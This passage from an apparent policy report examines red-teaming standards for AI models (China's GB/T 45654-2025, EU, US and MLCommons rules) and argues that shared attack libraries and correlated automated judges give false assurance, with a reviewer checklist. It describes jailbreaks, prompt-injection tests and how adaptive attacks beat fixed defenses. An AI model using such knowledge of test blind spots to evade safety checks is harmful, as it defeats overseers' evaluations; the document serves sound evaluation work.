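| Questions for testing generated content | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly |
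| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 20 for each of 13 topics, such as history, ethnicity and health | Monthly |

The standard sets a minimum size for the library and a minimum number of questions for each risk, but the provider chooses the questions, so two companies could both comply without having any in common. The main bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, and the minimums for each risk add up to 1,130, so the provider also decides which risks the remaining 870 or more cover.

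An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the main bank for people to check the model's answers, and at least 1,000 for automatic checking. Under both methods, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The assessor also draws at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

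The last rule is a good one, and the makers of attack libraries could copy it. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero and might look excellent in an ordinary red-team report, but it would fail under the Chinese standard.

The 90% rule applies to the whole sample and not to each risk, so a model can fail every question on one risk and still pass. Suppose a provider has a bank of exactly 2,000 questions, with 50 on terrorism and extremism. If its model answered all 50 unacceptably and everything else well, about 97.5% of its answers would be acceptable and it would pass easily. The rule also counts a mildly unfair remark and serious help for an attacker as one failure each. Chance affects the refusal test more, since the sample is smaller. A model that would refuse 94% of the questions it should refuse in the long run has roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching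 95% in a sample of 300.

The standard also encourages providers to train against their own tests. It recommends keeping a "safety risk test question bank", defined as questions that can cause the model to produce risky output, and using it to optimise the model before testing again. This may be the same bank the assessor uses, and no rule requires separate banks. The monthly update helps only if the provider adds new questions, and the standard sets no minimum for how many must change.

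Most of these are also questions rather than attacks. The assessment method doesn't require anyone to disguise a request, keep trying after a refusal or adapt to a filter. The standard tells providers to monitor for injection attacks and other malicious input, but the assessor checks this by reviewing documents and logs and doesn't have to attack anything. The list of 31 risks includes terrorism and content that other laws prohibit, but has no separate entry for help with biological weapons or hacking.

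Zhang Linghan, a law professor who is also listed as a drafter of the standard, appears to have a similar view of Chinese policy. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises an interview in which Zhang said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

The numbers have less legal force than they might seem to. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, and Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, notes that the committee behind it has no regulatory power, although regulators refer to the committee's specifications when they enforce the rules. The 90% rule is in the standard's main text, but the bank sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference".

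Providers still have a strong reason to comply, because services that can influence public opinion must file with the authorities, and the standard supports that process. The earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA's copy), called for providers to submit a safety assessment when they filed. In January and February 2026, 48 new services completed the procedure, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The authorities may take down public services that haven't filed, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, questions how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

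### What the voluntary standards cover

The most widely agreed international standard doesn't fill these gaps because it leaves out attacks. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published best practice for automated evaluations, building on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. The Network's document expressly excludes safeguard testing, red teaming and tests of agents. It excludes even automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, which are among the simplest safeguard tests. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results.

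The ten members have therefore agreed on much about how to measure what models can do, but their document contains no agreement on how to attack them. An evaluator could follow every recommendation and never try a jailbreak. The Network kept the scope narrow because it wrote the document for outside evaluators, who will probably begin with automated tests, and it says it may cover other kinds of testing later. A buyer or an official who sees the names of ten governments' testing bodies on the cover may wrongly assume that an evaluation that followed the document included red teaming.

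Some of the Network's advice would suit attack libraries anyway. It distinguishes scoring, which should always be the same for every model, from the prompts and settings used to get answers. Evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do may need different prompts for different models, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities. In red teaming, this would mean sharing the scoring rules and adapting the attacks to each target. Testers who replay a fixed library do nearly the opposite, especially if each laboratory uses its own judge to score the results.

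The Network also warns that automation favours whatever a machine can easily score. An attack library that grew mainly through automatic scoring would probably contain many attacks that make an agent send an email or reveal a password, and few that seek dangerous technical help. The Network's remedy is to compare the automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample.

The document describes Inspect and Moonshot as software that comes with many public benchmarks installed. This is the closest thing to joint official backing for common tools, but it only suggests where to find benchmarks, and the evaluator still has to justify each one.

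Singapore's starter kit is for companies that build applications on language models, so it deals more with products than with the underlying models, though it does cover resistance to adversarial prompts. The Network cites its advice that the right measure depends on the business. For example, a company might want its hiring tool to miss no strong candidate, or to let no unqualified one through. Filters against attacks involve the same choice, so a single pass mark for all of them would make little sense. A bank may accept many false alarms to catch nearly every attack, while a homework helper that blocked every tenth question would soon lose its users.

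MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, has gone furthest towards a common test of jailbreaks. The first version of its benchmark, version 0.5, was released in October 2025 and compared how safely a model answers plain harmful requests with how safely it answers the same requests inside known types of jailbreak. Text models scored about 20 percentage points lower on average when the requests were jailbroken. The comparison is useful because it distinguishes a model with weak safeguards from one whose safeguards work until somebody attacks them. But the drop has to be read together with the starting score, since the score of a model that already complies with most plain requests cannot fall much further. Version 1.0 followed in October 2026, and a company could easily start to cite it as proof of adequate testing because it provides a numerical score, which the laws do not.

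The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are devoting ISO/IEC 42119-7, one part of their series on AI testing, to red teaming. Such standards usually describe a procedure and the records to keep. An auditor could use one to confirm that a company planned its red teaming, carried it out and wrote down the results, but the paperwork would be poor evidence of whether the attackers were skilled enough to find anything.

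### Where the requirements agree

A hypothetical case shows how much the three systems differ. A developer runs 2,000 test items, and the model gives a harmful answer to 40 of them, or 2%. An outside tester then spends a day on the model and finds a universal jailbreak for biology. If the 2,000 items were the developer's Chinese question bank, the 98% rate of harmless answers would be well above the pass mark, and the standard wouldn't have required anyone to look for the jailbreak. In the EU, the jailbreak would be important evidence about whether the safeguards hold, and a signatory to the Code would have to consider it when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Under the American order, agencies would want to know how well the model can hack, which a biology jailbreak wouldn't affect.

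The frameworks agree on some points of measurement. The EU's Code and the Network both call for results that hold outside the laboratory. China's standard requires people as well as software to check the answers, and the Network recommends something similar. NIST and the Network both treat keeping test items secret as a protection against contamination, whereas the Chinese standard lets the provider write its own questions.

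Developers also help write the rules nearly everywhere. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft the Chinese standard, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were consulted on the American framework. The rules may therefore be biased, like the Arena's sponsored scenarios, towards dangers that the companies have already considered.

EU, Chinese and American requirements for attack testing agree mostly in wording, so a developer that has satisfied one authority has shown the other two rather little. In the EU's AI Act, "adversarial testing" means an open-ended search for ways to cause systemic risk. A Chinese "safety assessment" is mainly a scored set of questions, and an American "benchmarking process" measures hacking skill.

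| Rule or standard | Who chooses the attacks | Can the developer see them? | Are new attacks required? | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer and its outside evaluators | Yes, but the Code bars training on some outside evaluators' tests without permission | No set number, but methods must be state of the art | No fixed score; the AI Office can challenge the developer's case |
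| US executive order and framework | Agencies choose capability tests; the order mentions no attacks on safeguards | Agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | Not public | No published pass mark; a classified threshold decides which models are covered |
| NIST's AITE | Organisations that supply datasets; no attacks so far | No | No, though NIST plans to add tasks | No pass mark; a public leaderboard |
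| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | The provider, within 31 types of risk | Yes | Monthly updates of any size | 90% acceptable answers, at least 95% correct refusals, at most 5% wrong refusals |
| The Network's best practice | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Singapore's starter kit | The company testing its application | Yes | No legal duty | Depends on the application's purpose |
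| MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark | MLCommons | MLCommons advises caution about releasing details | No legal duty | No legal pass mark; version 0.5 reported how far attacks lowered safety |

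## How reliance on the same known attacks can give false assurance

A good score against a shared attack library is evidence about the attacks in that library. People go wrong when they treat it as evidence about attacks in general. A testing monoculture, in which many testers share the same blind spots, makes this mistake more likely. The argument has five steps:

1. Testers share attacks, and many of them end up using the same ones.
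2. Developers train their models and filters against those attacks.
3. Scores on the shared attacks improve more than resistance to other attacks does.
4. Regulators and customers read the scores as a measure of general robustness.
5. Attackers use something else.

This can happen without anyone cheating. The first two steps are good practice, since a developer that knew of a working attack and left it unblocked would be negligent. The danger comes from the last three steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

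### What a 1% success rate can hide

Suppose a developer has trained its model against every attack in a library, so that listed attacks now succeed 1% of the time. Unlisted attacks succeed 20% of the time. If attackers use each kind half the time, the true success rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. A tester who has only the library will report 1%, and running the library more often will only make the tester more certain of that figure.

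The developer can also keep improving the reported rate with little effect on the true rate. Cutting the listed rate from 1% to 0.5% would halve the reported rate but lower the true rate only to 10.25%. Cutting the unlisted rate from 20% to 15% would lower the true rate to 8%, but the library test would still give 1%.

The even split between listed and unlisted attacks is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

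| Share of attempts that use listed attacks | True success rate | Rate in the library test |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.9% | 1% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 18.1% | 1% |

The first row might describe opportunists who copy attacks from the internet, and the last row a patient attacker with one target. As defenses improve, attackers have reason to move down the table, because they gain nothing by repeating attacks that fail. Successful training is therefore one reason the score becomes less representative.

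The training still helped. If listed attacks also succeeded 20% of the time before training, and attacks are split evenly between listed and unlisted, the true success rate fell from 20% to 10.5%. That is a large improvement, but only half the drop from 20% to 1% that the developer could advertise.

### Three ways to share a blind spot

Using several testers helps only if they don't all miss the same things. Suppose each of three testers has a 40% chance of missing a certain flaw. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If they run identical tests, they all miss whatever the first one misses, so the chance remains 40%. A regulator with three clean reports could be in either situation. Testers can duplicate one another by using the same attacks, the same software or judges, or the same people, and fixing one of these doesn't fix the other two.

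The overlap in attacks is easiest to document in academic research. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests. More than 5,700 papers cite these two or their main derivatives, so a researcher who tests on three well-known datasets may be using closely related material. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are nearly identical to another request, and 11% are practically exact copies. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% of AdvBench is unique, compared with almost 94% of a same-sized sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench has far fewer duplicates, at 16% by the same threshold. Citations measure influence on research, however, and governments and large companies may use quite different private sets.

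A dataset that everyone uses can also make attacks look more effective than they are. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) points out that common datasets include requests for medical advice and extreme political opinions, which a developer may legitimately allow. The researchers compiled 179 requests about weapons that any public model should refuse, and many jailbreaks that had looked very effective on other datasets were much less useful for these. A single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposed the requests, so the new dataset may have blind spots of its own.

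Testers who share software can all miss the same ability in a model. OpenAI notes that a test harness (the program that runs the model through a task) may let a model finish a long task if the harness saves progress and retries failed actions. The same model might never finish in a simpler harness. Three laboratories using the same simple harness would then wrongly agree that an agent can't carry out a certain attack.

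Language models that judge the results can make the same errors even when rival companies built the models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten automated judges, built from five open-weight models, choose the better of two answers, and measured how strongly the judges' errors correlated. They calculate that n judges with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so ten judges with a correlation of 0.206 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

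Stronger judges were less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A panel of six leading judges was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker open-weight judges raised that to 3.8.

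More independent panels were not always more accurate. On that dataset, the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. These judges were comparing answers rather than deciding whether a jailbreak had worked, so the exact figures may not apply to red teaming. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different type of automated grader, so the problem extends beyond one kind of judge.

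*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares common safety judges with human labels on 6,642 responses and finds that the judges' accuracy often fell to nearly chance when the attack, the model and the type of harm varied. An automated filter had already flagged all of these responses as harmful, but by the paper's counts people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Because the sample included only flagged responses, it reveals false alarms far better than missed successes. The general-purpose judges in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* mostly made the opposite error and missed harmful answers. A shared judge can therefore report a weakness that doesn't exist or miss a real one, and agreement between the laboratories that use it won't show which error has occurred.

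The pool of outside testers is also small. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports prompt-injection tests run with Gray Swan, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. A scenario Gray Swan never thought of would be missing from the evidence on both companies' models. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a critical essay, names only Apollo Research, METR and UK AISI as the most notable evaluators. Other specialists include Irregular, which tested Astra's hacking ability for OpenAI.

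Companies also test their own models. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026). In-house testing brings in different people, but they aren't independent of the developer. Nobody seems to have measured how often the leading contractors miss the same flaw, so the 40% in the example is a warning of what could happen, not an estimate.

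### Scores on familiar and fresh tests

Developers' training against known attacks is well documented. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, and Astra's resistance to indirect prompt injections in the company's own tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The company has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models do too well on them. Public tests of safety classifiers are also becoming uninformative. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that many classifiers have F1 scores (a measure combining precision and recall) above 95% on several public benchmarks but substantially lower scores on a separate test set called ISE. However, the developers had first removed about 16% of the public items because the labels conflicted with their own policy, which may have made the public benchmarks easier.

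High scores on known attacks could still reflect a general improvement. To find out, researchers have to test the same system on both familiar and new attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are filters that classify requests as safe or harmful, on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones.

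These accuracy figures need adjusting because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A filter that lets nearly everything through scores well on harmless prompts, so its accuracy would fall on the new set even if it caught harmful requests equally well in both. The last two columns below estimate accuracy on harmful prompts alone, assuming each filter handled harmless prompts equally well in both sets.

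| Guardrail | Public, all prompts | New, all prompts | Public, harmful only (estimate) | New, harmful only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

After this correction, most of LlamaGuard's apparent decline disappears, because it was already missing most of the harmful requests in the public set. The two filters with the best public scores still lose more than half their accuracy. A buyer who chose by public score would pick Qwen3Guard, although Granite-Guardian caught more of the new attacks.

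Young can't say why the scores fell. Contamination is one possibility, but the new prompts were also subtler, and Young wrote them expecting that style of attack to succeed. A fairer comparison would also include new prompts written in the same style as the public ones. If the filters did well on those, contamination would be an unlikely explanation.

The gap is much smaller for general chat models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models on safety prompts from 2024 and on new ones. The same automated judge scored responses to both sets from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal), and the average score was only 0.06 lower on the new prompts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1 on both sets because the companies' moderation systems blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Without those two, the average drop was about 0.07.

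Some scores changed much more than the average. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.49, and Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, which moved Kimi from fourth to ninth. Half of the fresh prompts included a simple jailbreak, so harder prompts may explain part of the fall. The benchmark itself also has somewhat limited diversity, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models wrote, criticised and judged the English prompts.

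These two studies support the third step of the argument but found effects of different sizes. Qwen3Guard missed roughly 9% of familiar harmful prompts and 70% of new ones, a gap of about 61 percentage points, compared with 19 in the invented example. Results for most of the chat models changed little. Neither study let an attacker adapt to the system under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defenses. Almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defenses in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

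A fixed list can also leave out a whole type of harm. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automated attackers can search a list more thoroughly than people can, but cannot detect that an entry is missing. Someone who knows where a model will be used is more likely to notice. Gaikwad doubts that incident reports after release would fill the gaps, because incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. Harms to people whom that news rarely covers would be slow to reach the list.

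Gaikwad put HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An automated judge marked none of the 75 English responses unsafe, but marked 35 of the 375 responses in the other languages (9.3%) unsafe. No native speakers checked the labels. The requests covered the same harms in every language, so the result, like that of the Network's multilingual exercise, concerns languages rather than a harm missing from the list. Machine translation was enough to find these weaknesses, which suggests that automation can fill some gaps once a person has thought of them.

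### Why each tester may still choose the common test

Testers might use shared tests even if those tests leave shared gaps. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how sensible individual choices can lead to this kind of outcome. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

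Write A for the algorithm and H for a firm's own human evaluators. U_A and U_H are the expected values of the first firm's hire under each method. U_AH is the expected value of the second firm's hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used its own evaluators, and U_AA, U_HA and U_HH follow the same pattern. The result needs two conditions:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either one is still better, on average, than the second candidate on the same ranking. The second firm therefore gains from a fresh ranking, so U_AH is greater than U_AA when the two methods are equally accurate.
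- The second firm does better when the first firm chose with a less accurate ranking, because better candidates remain. U_HH is therefore greater than U_AH.

As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between the two methods, so U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH. The left side is also the total value of both hires when both firms use the algorithm. If both used their own evaluators, the total would be U_H + U_HH, which is larger by the second condition. If the algorithm were slightly better, each firm would choose it whatever the other did, although their combined hires would still be better if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such an algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy, provided the two conditions hold.

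A similar conflict can arise in red teaming. Suppose a shared library misses a flaw with probability 0.3, while each tester's own methods miss it with probability 0.4. Each tester individually does better with the library. But three testers who all use it will all miss the flaw 30% of the time, compared with 6.4% for three who work independently. The library's miss rate would have to fall below 6.4% for three identical tests to do better than three independent ones.

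The theorem itself doesn't carry over, because it depends on firms competing for people only one of them can hire, whereas two testers can report the same flaw. Even in hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the loss in one market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk. That conclusion is about overall welfare, though, and in security a single missed flaw can matter more than the average result.

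### A crash test on one side of the car

In a well-documented case from car safety, manufacturers improved what a common test measures. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, introduced the small-overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by June 2016, and that nearly three-quarters of these earned a "good" rating afterwards.

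IIHS then took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst, the Toyota RAV4, the structure intruded up to 13 inches further into the passenger's side than into the driver's. Inspection alone wouldn't have found the problem. The Subaru Forester looked the same on both sides but would have earned only a marginal rating on the passenger's.

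The manufacturers had not cheated, because IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. Toyota likewise said it had acted without waiting to re-engineer both sides, in a statement published in Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers*.

IIHS also ran an older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of two of these SUVs. Both did well, including the RAV4. IIHS says this is because manufacturers sell the same models in countries that drive on the left, where testers crash the other side. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test, so manufacturers had less reason to protect both sides. Two vehicles are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that a second tester can make a product safer by running a slightly different test than by repeating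 the first tester's.

The problem was also fairly easy to fix. After the 2016 results, IIHS said it might add a passenger-side rating. *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test* reported that 10 of 13 mid-size cars earned good ratings in the first official results in 2017. An IIHS engineer quoted in The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) said that "some manufacturers were paying attention" and that many of the cars had improved passenger airbags.

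The car-crash analogy understates the problem for AI because attackers adapt to defenses. Protecting the driver's side of a car helps in the same share of crashes every year, since the protection doesn't affect which side hits a tree. But an attacker who learns that a model resists the listed attacks will look for others.

### From a good score to an official's decision

The crash-test case supports the second and third steps of the argument better than the fourth. It shows that manufacturers concentrated on what the test measured, but not that officials or buyers misunderstood the ratings.

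For AI, the fourth step is still mostly a prediction. No authority has publicly accepted a score against a shared attack library as proof that a model is safe. China's question banks come closest, since providers can choose their own questions and pass at a fixed score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns officials that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. But busy officials may remember a 99% score more readily than the warning that comes with it.

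The fifth step has better support, though most of the evidence comes from tests rather than real crimes. Adaptive attackers beat defenses that withstand fixed sets of attacks, and UK AISI has found new universal jailbreaks in systems that had already been through several rounds of repair. Claims about actual attackers are harder to check. SecurityWeek, for example, reported an alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, but Anthropic disputed it. There are no good public figures on how often criminals use known attacks and how often they develop their own. Changing that proportion in the invented model moves its result from 2.9% to 18.1%.

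### The case for a common minimum set

The original crash test probably saved many drivers, even though it overlooked passengers. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjustment for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics. The figure covers all frontal crashes because federal data don't identify small-overlap crashes, where the benefit is probably larger. When the program began, only about 10% of tested vehicles earned a good rating. By 2023 virtually all did, on both the driver and passenger sides. IIHS achieved this by adding to its test. It would have been a mistake to abandon the original version because manufacturers had designed for it.

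A shared attack library could similarly keep old flaws from returning in AI systems. A fixed list suits this purpose because a test for an old flaw has to repeat the attack that exposed it. Any retraining or new filter might undo an earlier repair, which is why OpenAI runs regression tests. Training on the old jailbreaks would spoil a measure of general robustness, but it doesn't spoil this check, which only tests whether the known attacks still fail.

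A fixed test set can also help show whether training has taught a model to resist attacks beyond those it saw. In each of OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for Astra, half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A small gap between the scores on the two halves would suggest that the training had done this, while a large gap would be a warning even if the combined score looked good.

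Small developers probably gain the most from public libraries. Gaikwad's test in six languages used a public set of requests, a free translation model and a free safety classifier, and ran on a consumer laptop in about two hours. A ten-person company that can't hire a red team for every release can still run a two-hour test. Without a common set, it would more likely run no attacks than invent better ones.

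Buyers and researchers also need common tests to compare models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the judge changed which of two models looked safer. A rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. If two companies could each choose a judge, both could truthfully report that their own model was safer. A common judge might be wrong about both models, but it would score them by the same standard, and researchers could check its verdicts against people's. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that companies submit their internal tests to independent organisations, which could run them on rivals' models without making the tests public.

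Testers can use a common library alongside their own independent work. In the example with three testers, suppose one runs the common library, which has a 0.3 chance of missing the flaw, and the other two keep their own methods. All three would then miss it 4.8% of the time (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4), less often than three independent testers without the library. If all three ran the library and then searched separately, the figure would fall to about 1.9% (0.3 × 0.4³). The real figures would be higher, because a flaw subtle enough for the library to miss is also more likely to be missed by the testers' own searches. But a regulator that made a common library compulsory would still get most of the library's benefit, as long as testers had time and money left to look for attacks that aren't in it.

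## Checking whether testing goes beyond the shared library

Regulators and outside reviewers usually have to judge a red-team exercise from the developer's written report. Suppose the report says that 2,000 attacks had a success rate of 0.5%. To learn how far that result depends on attacks the developer already knew, a reviewer can ask six questions, in this order:

1. Where did the attacks come from?
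2. How old are they?
3. How many distinct families do they form?
4. Had the developer seen them before the test?
5. How much time did testers spend on new attacks?
6. Did the testers work independently of one another?

The early questions take the least work to answer, and sometimes no others are needed. If all 2,000 attacks came from one public dataset, the reviewer can ask for new testing straight away.

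### Origin and age

The developer should give a separate success rate for each source of attacks, such as public datasets, competitions, an institute's private set, and attacks testers wrote for this model. A combined rate can hide a serious weakness. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack included in AgentDojo, a public benchmark, worked 11% of the time. Red teamers from the American and British institutes then used some of the tasks in one simulated workplace to write new attacks for this model, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. At those rates, pooling 950 runs of the old attack with 50 runs of the new one would give a combined rate of 14.5%.

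To judge an attack's age, the reviewer needs to know when someone first recorded it and when it last worked on a current model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that contamination audits record the time between a test's release and the model's training data cutoff. For attacks, the date of the last safeguard update matters too, because a developer can train a filter on recent jailbreaks without retraining the model.

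### How many families the attacks form

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero, and Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, show how to calculate an upper limit. Their subject is small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

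p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts the bound is 0.99%, and the shortcut 3/n gives 1%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists often use this shortcut, and regulators expect it when a trial has not shown a particular side effect.

But if the 300 attempts are 30 variants from each of 10 attack families, and the variants in a family always succeed or fail together, the testers have made only 10 independent observations. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so all 300 attempts could fail even if a quarter of all attack families work.

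The 1% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, they are a random sample of the attacks the reviewer is worried about, and the judge detects every success. If the judge catches only half of the successes, the bound doubles to about 2%. The 26% figure assumes independent families instead of independent attempts, and it is a worst case because variants rarely behave identically. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a sliding scale between fully independent items and groups that count as one observation each. With a correlation of 0.2 between variants, the 300 attempts would count as about 44 independent ones, and the bound would be 6.6%. The reviewer can't estimate that correlation from 300 failed attempts, because the results don't vary, so the estimate has to come from an earlier test in which some attacks worked.

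The number of families also depends on who groups the attacks. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks with very similar wording, and separately used language models to sort all attempts into 27 strategies. An average attempt used about four strategies, so the strategies overlap. A reviewer who treated them as 27 independent families would get an upper bound of about 10.5% if all of them failed. Developers should therefore explain how they grouped the attacks, and preferably let the reviewer regroup them.

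### Whether the developer had seen the attacks

The developer should list which attacks were public, which ones testers had shared with it, and which had passed through its own servers in earlier tests. The reviewer can then compare success rates on familiar and held-out attacks. Suppose 5 of 500 public attacks succeed (1%) and 25 of 500 held-out attacks succeed (5%). The gap is 4 percentage points. Using Miller's formula for two separate sets of items, its standard error is

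√(0.01 × 0.99/500 + 0.05 × 0.95/500) ≈ 1.07 percentage points

and the 95% interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 1.07, or roughly 2 to 6 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

The calculation assumes independent items and enough data for a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Both sets here are larger, but five successes is a small count. Newcombe's method, which handles small counts better, gives an interval of 1.9 to 6.3 points, so the approximation makes little difference. Families of similar attacks can matter much more, because their results may not be independent. In DROP, a reading test, the standard error tripled when Miller accounted for questions that shared a passage. Tripling the error here would widen the interval to between about −2 and 10 points, so the gap could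 be due to chance alone.

Attributing the gap to the developer's exposure to the public attacks also assumes that both sets are equally difficult. A reviewer can check this with an older model whose training and safeguards predate the public attacks. If that model also does 4 points worse on the held-out set, the held-out attacks are probably just harder.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a test of whether a medical safety benchmark's private cases would expose systems deliberately contaminated with its public cases, which made up 30% of the benchmark. One system had the public cases and recommended answers in its prompt, and another was trained on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly lower on the private ones. The owner of an attack library could likewise train a small model to refuse only the public attacks. If the library's held-out attacks failed to expose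 that model, they would be unlikely to expose a real developer's.

### How much time went to new attacks

Reported red-teaming hours may be imprecise. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers estimated total hours from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported. They warn that participants may have overstated their time. A reviewer should ask whether the hours come from logs or memory, and how much of that time testers spent rerunning existing attacks.

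The reviewer also needs to know what testers did with their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can change the results. Testers who spend a hundred hours working through a checklist could easily find less than testers who have twenty hours and are free to follow a promising lead.

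It is just as useful to know why testers stopped. They may have run out of time, or new kinds of failure may have become rare. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next test session will show a new kind of failure. If 12 kinds each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, that chance is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%. *STADS* (2018) applies this approach, which ecologists use to study undiscovered species, to software testing.

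A tester who checks the estimate every day and stops when it looks good may have stopped on a day when it looked good by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with an upper bound that remains valid however often the tester checks. On records of real coding-agent sessions, this bound was tighter than even a Good–Turing bound that did not account for repeated checks.

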